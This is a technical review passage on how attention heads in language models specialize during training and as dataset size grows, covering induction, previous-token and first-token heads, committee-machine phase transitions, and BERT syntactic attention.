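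Two heads with different functions can look as if one had replaced the other. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) studied words such as "lamb", which means different things in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". It measured the distance between a model's representations of the same word in two sentences, then tested how well that distance predicted people's ratings of how related the two meanings are. In Pythia-14M, the predictions improved sharply between steps 1,000 and 2,000. At about the same time, two heads in layer 3 began to attend strongly from the noun to the word before it.

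Rivière and Trott then disabled these heads at every checkpoint by setting their query and key weights to zero. Disabling head (3,1) did more harm early in training, and disabling head (3,2) did more harm later. Overall, disabling them lowered the model's score by about 21 percentage points more than disabling other heads in the same layer did, with scores measured as a share of the intact model's.

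The researchers call this "passing the baton", but the second head didn't take over the first one's function. When they put extra words before the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb", the first head still attended to "friendly", whereas the second attended to "of". In the original test sentences, the informative word always came right before the noun, so a head that only attended to the previous word did just as well. The apparent handover is also based on ablations of a single training run. In nine further runs, the heads' attention changed at similar steps, but the strongest head was in layer 3 in about half of them and in layer 4 in the rest.

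Pythia-410M provides little evidence either way. Disabling six promising heads had an effect about 30 times smaller than in Pythia-14M, and no clear effect on the representations that best matched human ratings. Rivière and Trott suggest that the larger model's 384 heads have overlapping functions, which would make a change of roles hard to detect by disabling heads.

### A steady number of induction heads

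The induction heads that form early aren't necessarily the ones that perform induction at the end of training. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) tested every head at up to ten checkpoints in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a model that uses only some of its weights for each token. Each head's selectivity is its prefix-matching attention divided by a baseline for other positions, and heads with a selectivity of at least 50 counted as induction heads. In ablations of the finished models, the heads that met this threshold accounted for 94% to 100% of the effect on induction.

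Each model soon had between three and six induction heads, and the number then changed little. But the first and final sets had an overlap of only 0.29 to 0.33, meaning that about a third of all the heads in either set were in both. (A set of five heads and a set of four with two in common would have an overlap of 2/7, or 0.29.) Individual heads changed dramatically:

| Head | Selectivity when induction heads first appeared | Selectivity at the end |
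|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, L7H15 | 165 | 3 |
| OLMoE, L6H1 | 156 | 1 |
| OLMoE, L9H8 | 25 | 165 |
| OLMo, L12H8 | 1 | 56 |
| Pythia, L4H4 | 172 | 182 |

OLMo's overlap is low only because it gained induction heads without losing any. In the other two models, new induction heads did replace old ones, but Xu had only one training run of each, so nobody knows how typical those runs are.

Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, tracked which of OLMo-7B's 1,024 heads helped it recall facts, such as the capital of Canada, during training. The number rose from 113 to 423. The set of heads that contributed specifically to the answers changed most, with an overlap of only 0.2 between the last intermediate checkpoint and the final model. However, that checkpoint came less than a third of the way through training, so the low overlap doesn't show that roles were still changing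 near the end. The categories also exaggerate the turnover, because a head that starts to contribute to other words as well moves from "answer-specific" to a broader category, even if it contributes to the answers as much as before.

### What former induction heads do

A head can also lose its induction pattern and still matter for induction, though not every head does. Xu found that ablating three induction heads in Pythia 1B lowered accuracy on an induction test by 10.2 percentage points when induction heads first appeared. By the end of training, these three heads attended mainly to the first token, and ablating them did no harm. In OLMoE, L6H1 came to attend to the earlier copy of the current token instead of the token after that copy, but ablating it still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, a large share of the finished model's accuracy of about 4.8% on this test. Finding the earlier copy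 is a step in induction, so L6H1 had moved to another part of the same circuit.

Other heads move from induction to a more abstract function. Function-vector heads produce a compact representation of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that many of these heads start as induction heads, but never saw the reverse change. They speculate that induction makes the more complex function easier to learn. In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads harmed learning from examples little more than removing random heads did. A researcher who labels heads at an early checkpoint could therefore label one by a function it will later lose, and miss the function that matters more for learning from examples.

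In the small language model that Wang and colleagues studied, three first-layer heads also seem to have started with a simple role, predicting short, common token sequences. Two later became previous-token heads, and the third came to match brackets and quotation marks.

### First-token heads form on a different schedule

Heads that attended mainly to the first token kept doing so. Xu found that none of them dropped out of this group in any of the three models, at any threshold. This is the only role in the comparison that was permanent in all three, and most heads ended up in it:

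| Training tokens | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 11% | | |
| 20–23 billion | | 0% | 4% |
| 80 billion | 46% | | |
| 104–117 billion | | 7% | 42% |
| 264 billion | | 70% | |
| 300–419 billion | 58% | | 51% |
| End of training | 58% | 81% | 76% |

On Xu's test, many heads converged on one behavior instead of splitting into distinct roles. The test used sequences of random tokens, though, and the same heads may do more on ordinary text.

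Xu describes the growth as gradual in Pythia and OLMoE but sharp in OLMo, where the share jumped from 7% to 70% between neighboring checkpoints. Those checkpoints are 70,000 training steps apart, so the jump is sharp only compared with the other two models. OLMo and OLMoE had the same type of training data, which suggests their architectures caused the difference, but one run of each isn't enough to be sure.

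In OLMo, three induction heads had formed by 23 billion tokens, and half of all heads were first-token heads by 264 billion. OLMoE reached the same milestones at 20 and 419 billion. Xu concludes that induction comes 10 to 20 times earlier in tokens. The size of the gap depends on the chosen milestones, because Xu compares the formation of three induction heads with the point when half of all heads are first-token heads. A tenth of OLMoE's heads were first-token heads by 41 billion tokens, about twice the token count for its three induction heads. In Pythia, three induction heads and the first tenth of the first-token heads appeared at the same checkpoint, so their order is unknown.

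Even in a single model, the date of specialization depends on what a researcher measures. Pythia-1B learned agreement by step 2,000 and had induction heads by step 3,000. Its leading agreement head changed between steps 8,000 and 18,000, and the share of first-token heads didn't pass one half until after step 38,000. The earliest and latest of these dates differ by a factor of at least 19.

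## Is specialization set by training time or by the amount of data?

Both seem to matter, but most experiments can't separate them because when a network trains on each example only once, doubling the number of steps also doubles the data. Changing the batch size partly separates them. In Aoyama and colleagues' formula for induction heads, doubling the batch size reduces the number of steps before the heads emerge by 23%. The number of steps would halve if only the amount of data mattered, and wouldn't change if only training time did.

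Physicists study the effect of data more cleanly by training a network on a fixed set of examples until it settles, then asking how many examples the set must contain before the hidden units take on different roles. The term "specialization transition" can therefore refer to a critical amount of data as well as a moment in training.

### Critical amounts of data in two-layer networks

The classic results concern committee machines, which are two-layer networks with fixed outgoing weights, like the student in the two-unit example. *The committee machine* (Aubin, Maillard and colleagues, 2018) describes the transition in terms of the number of examples per input dimension. Below a critical number, even an optimal learner gives all its hidden units the same weights, while above it each hidden unit correlates strongly with one teacher unit.

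Scarce data favor identical units for two reasons. A student gets rid of most of its error by learning the teacher's average direction, so a few examples say much less about how the teacher units differ. There are also more weight settings in which the student units overlap equally with every teacher unit than settings in which each unit matches a different one. In the version that Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr, in *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines*, solved in 1998, the network settles where the quantity

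$$f = \alpha K \epsilon_g - s$$

is lowest. Here $\epsilon_g$ is the generalization error, $K$ is the number of hidden units, and the entropy $s$ measures how many weight settings share the same overlaps. The amount of data is $\alpha = P/(TNK)$, where $P$ is the number of examples, $N$ the number of inputs, and $T$ the "temperature", which describes how noisy training is. When $\alpha$ is small, the entropy dominates and the units stay alike. When it is large, the lower error of specialized units matters more.

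$\alpha$ is the number of examples per weight, divided by the temperature. For two hidden units, the critical value of $\alpha$ is about 23.7. At a temperature of 10, that means about 237 examples per weight, or 474 per input dimension. The formula is exact only for very high temperatures.

Oostwal, Straat and Biehl (2019), in *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks*, repeated the calculation for ReLU units:

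| Activation | Hidden units | Critical value of $\alpha$ | Transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped | 2 | 23.7 | continuous |
| S-shaped | 5 | 46.6 | discontinuous |
| S-shaped | very many | 69.1 | discontinuous |
| ReLU | 2 | 6.1 | continuous |
| ReLU | 10 | 6.2 | continuous |
| ReLU | very many | 6.28 | continuous |

In a continuous transition, the difference between $R$ and $S$ grows from zero as the dataset passes the critical size. In a discontinuous one, it jumps. With three or more S-shaped units, the specialized and unspecialized states exist side by side for a range of dataset sizes. For five units, the specialized state first appears at 44.3 and becomes the preferred one at 46.6, but the unspecialized state remains locally stable until 62.8. (Oostwal and colleagues compare only the kinds of transition, because the values for the two activation functions aren't on a common scale.)

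Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, removed the restriction to high temperatures. For networks with many ReLU units, they found a continuous transition at about $2\pi T + 0.57$ examples per weight, where $T$ is the temperature. This is 6.9 at $T = 1$ and 0.57 without noise. However, Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, report that ReLU transitions can change from continuous to discontinuous with finite datasets.

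### Enough data doesn't guarantee specialization

These calculations identify the state a network would settle in if training could reach it. *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines* (Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik, 1998) compared the theory with networks of ten S-shaped units and 150 inputs, trained by stochastic gradient descent on a fixed set of 7,500 examples. At small learning rates, the errors on the plateaus agreed well with the theory. But the researchers cautioned that the sharp transition could not be expected to occur in the same place, because its location depends on how likely training is to produce each state, and nobody knew those probabilities for gradient descent.

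They also found that with many S-shaped units, the unspecialized state stays locally stable however large the dataset is. Gradient descent can therefore get stuck there even when there is enough data for specialization.

Other algorithms can fail in the same way. For committee machines with many hidden units, Aubin and colleagues found a large range of dataset sizes in which good generalization is possible in principle, but the algorithm widely believed to be the best efficient one doesn't achieve it. For networks whose width is proportional to the number of inputs, *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) reports a discontinuous transition to a specialized solution that practical algorithms may struggle to find.

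Pérez Ortiz and colleagues found that gradient descent can reach solutions that generalize as well as those from the noisy training the theory describes. But they identified a hard phase, in which noisy training took exponentially long to reach the specialized state. To study that state, they started the student close to the teacher.

### Three phases in a model of attention

In November 2026, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová asked the same question about attention heads in *Attention Head Specialization*. They used the single-location task and the main example from the online version, which has two heads and a signal that combines a constant direction with one whose sign flips at random. Here, though, the layer trains on a fixed set of $N$ sequences, minimizing the training loss plus a penalty of $\lambda/2$ times the sum of the squared weights. The amount of data is $\alpha = N/D$, where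 $D$ is the number of entries in a token's vector.

The trained heads can be in one of three phases, depending on the amount of data and the penalty:

| Phase | Overlaps with the constant direction | Overlaps with the flipping direction | Distance between the heads' vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical heads | equal and positive | both zero | zero |
| Heads that differ only by fitting noise | equal and positive | both zero | above zero |
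| Specialized heads | equal and positive | equal in size, opposite in sign | above zero |

In the noise-fitting phase, the two heads become different from each other but do not specialize. Their vectors separate along directions that reflect chance patterns in the training sequences, and neither head learns anything about the flipping direction.

This phase appears only when the penalty is weak. With a stronger penalty, the heads go straight from identical to specialized as the dataset grows. The noise-fitting state also delays specialization, so at some dataset sizes the heads specialize under a moderate penalty but not under a much weaker or much stronger one.

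The transition to specialized heads is continuous. The overlaps with the flipping direction grow from zero, and the error curve has a kink. The calculation relies on an assumption that nobody has proved for this model, but layers trained from ten random starts agreed with the calculation.

In a second version, the strengths of the signal's directions are random with mean zero. At first, more data increases the test error because the layer fits noise. As the dataset grows further, the heads learn the strongest direction and then the weaker ones, each direction at its own critical dataset size. This resembles the staged separation during training, with dataset size in place of training time.

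These critical sizes depend on the learning method as well as the data. An ideal statistical method could begin to detect a direction of variance $\nu$ once $\alpha$ exceeded $1/\nu^2$. For tokens with 4,000 entries, the thresholds for variances of 5 and 4 are 160 and 250 sequences. The attention layer needs more sequences, and how many more depends on the penalty.

The researchers also trained a transformer to convergence on datasets of different sizes, made up of artificial sequences in which each token depended on three groups of earlier positions, some more important than others. As the dataset grew, the transformer's predictions first resembled those of a model that used two groups, then those of a model that used all three. This supports the idea that networks need more data to learn weaker patterns, but it doesn't show which heads learned which groups, because the researchers compared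 only predictions.

### One number controls both the time and the data

For the version with random strengths, the researchers derived how the critical amount of data relates to the time at which heads specialize in online training. Both quantities depend on $C$, which measures how sharply the average loss curves downward as the heads start to align with the strongest direction.

In online training, the overlap grows exponentially at rate $C$, so the wait is about $\ln(\sqrt{D}/\eta)/C$, where $\eta$ is the initial weight scale. For a fixed dataset, let $m$ be the size of the heads' overlaps with the strongest direction. When $m$ is small, the quantity that training minimizes is approximately

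$$\text{constant} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\lambda - \alpha C)\,m^2$$

The penalty raises this quantity as $m$ grows, and the data lower it. If $\alpha C$ is less than $\lambda$, the best solution nearby has no alignment at all. Once $\alpha C$ exceeds $\lambda$, alignment pays off. The critical amount of data is therefore $\lambda/C$, and the two results combine into

$$\frac{\tau_{\text{spec}}}{\ln(\sqrt{D}/\eta)} \;\to\; \frac{1}{C} \qquad\qquad \frac{\alpha_{\text{spec}}}{\lambda} \;\to\; \frac{1}{C}$$

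where $\tau_{\text{spec}}$ is the specialization time and $\alpha_{\text{spec}}$ the critical number of sequences per dimension. Consider two heads, five tokens with 5,000 entries each, an initial scale of 0.001 and a penalty of $\lambda = 3$. Expanding the loss for small overlaps gives these values:

| Variance of the signal | $C$ | Critical sequences per dimension | Specialization time |
|---|---|---|---|
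| 4 | 0.19 | 15.6 | 58 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 7.8 | 29 |
| 16 | 0.77 | 3.9 | 15 |

Doubling the signal's variance halves both the data and the training time needed for specialization. In simulations with a variance of 8, the heads specialized close to the predicted point in both kinds of training.

The relation holds only in certain limits, and it covers only the first separation of the heads, along a single strongest direction. The result for time assumes very long token vectors, then very small starting weights, and training on the average loss without a penalty. The result for data assumes that $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are both very large, which excludes the noise-fitting phase and any network that memorizes a small dataset. The researchers expect the mechanism to hold in more realistic settings, but with different values for the time and the amount of data.

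Time and data aren't interchangeable, even though they share a factor of $1/C$. Doubling a large penalty doubles the data the heads need, but the formula for online training contains no penalty. Smaller starting weights lengthen training but don't change which solution best fits a given dataset. In principle, researchers could use these differences to test whether time or data limits specialization in a particular network.

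### BERT on fixed datasets

Chen and colleagues found that syntactic attention structure appears in BERT as the loss drops during training. To see how this depends on data, Catteau and colleagues trained a small BERT model from scratch on fixed datasets of different sizes. The model had 4 layers, 8 heads per layer, and 512-entry token vectors.

The experiment used 21 dataset sizes, from 1,000 to 60,000 sequences of 128 tokens, taken from books and English Wikipedia. Each larger dataset contained all the smaller ones. The experiment included five models per size, trained with different random seeds. The same words in each sequence stayed masked on every pass, so repeated passes didn't create new examples.

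Every run had 10,000 steps with 256 sequences per step, which is 2,560 passes through the smallest dataset but about 43 through the largest. Models trained for this long can overfit, so the researchers used early stopping. They saved a checkpoint every 250 steps and reported results for the one with the lowest loss on 2,048 held-out sequences.

The unlabeled attachment score (UAS), the share of words whose grammatical parent the attention identifies, measured syntactic attention on 1,000 annotated newspaper sentences. As the dataset grew, the score rose sharply over a limited range of sizes. In that range, the loss curves changed abruptly and the five seeds differed most from one another.

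The researchers tracked some models through 15,000 training steps on 5,000, 20,000 or 60,000 sequences. Syntactic attention appeared only when the dataset was large enough. Its score rose abruptly, together with a drop in the loss, and then stayed high. Models with too little data overfitted early instead.

The researchers also trained models at half, twice and four times the original learning rate, with two seeds for each rate, to check whether the result depended on how fast the models learned. Syntactic attention still emerged as the dataset grew, but they note that with early stopping, the critical number of sequences depends on the learning rate.

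Finally, they scored the four most common grammatical relations separately, using the best head for each. These relations link a noun to its preposition or possessive marker, a noun to another noun that modifies it, a noun to its determiner, and a verb to its subject. All four emerged at about the same dataset size. The researchers say this suggests that the model acquires syntactic structure in a coordinated way. In their solvable model, directions of different strength have different critical dataset sizes, so the four relations may be about equally strong, or they may all depend on some other ability that needs a certain amount of data.

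### How strong is the case for a phase transition?

Catteau and colleagues say that the BERT results strongly suggest a phase transition as the amount of data changes, but acknowledge that experiments on finite networks can't establish one. In physics, a phase transition is a point where a quantity such as the error stops changing smoothly with the conditions, which strictly happens only in an infinitely large system. In any real network, a true transition would look like a steep but smooth rise, and many other processes also produce steep rises.

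Lavie and colleagues found that a single attention head without softmax shifted to copying through a crossover, a gradual change with no transition. For softmax attention, they predicted how the critical number of sequences should depend on sequence length and vocabulary size, and trained networks matched the prediction. The BERT experiment used only one model size, so it can't show whether the rise gets steeper in larger models, as it should if the rise approximates a true transition.

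It is also unclear which ratio of data to network size would matter for BERT. The largest dataset has about 1.2 million masked words to predict, and the model has about 12.6 million weights in its attention and hidden layers. In the committee machines without training noise, the transition came at roughly one example per weight, so that ratio doesn't apply here.

The researchers suggest that the greater variation between seeds could help locate a transition, because physical systems fluctuate strongly near a continuous transition. But variation would increase around any steep rise if, for example, two of five models had formed syntactic heads and three hadn't. Plotting the five scores individually would at least show whether they fall into two groups.

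Early stopping is a more serious problem because it ties training time to the amount of data. Suppose syntactic heads always take 4,000 steps to form and the held-out loss is always lowest after 20 passes through the dataset. Twenty passes take about 2,300 steps with 30,000 sequences and 4,700 with 60,000. Early stopping would then select a checkpoint with syntactic heads only for datasets of more than about 51,000 sequences. The score would jump at that size, even though the heads take 4,000 steps to form regardless of the amount of data.

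The longer runs are evidence against this simple version, since models with too little data didn't develop syntactic attention later in training either. But they don't rule out every explanation based on time. Once a model has memorized its training sequences, little loss remains to drive the formation of new heads. Syntactic heads might therefore form only if the model learns grammar before it memorizes the data, which would depend on the speed of both processes. The researchers propose training with an explicit penalty until the models converge, using several procedures. If syntactic attention then appeared at the same dataset size with every procedure, that would be much better evidence that the amount of data sets the threshold.

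Even then, a rise in the overall score wouldn't show that heads had specialized. Chen and colleagues' version of the UAS uses the best head for each relation, but the overall score here comes from the single head that finds the most parents across all relations. If that head learned to attend to neighboring words, that could account for part of the rise, since even a fixed-distance rule found a fair share of the parents in Clark and colleagues' tests.

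The relation-by-relation scores are more informative because each can come from a different head, but they could all come from the same one. Reporting which head was best for each relation would show whether they do. Comparing the pooled relation-by-relation scores with the best single head's score, as for the training-time results, would show whether a gap appears at the critical size.
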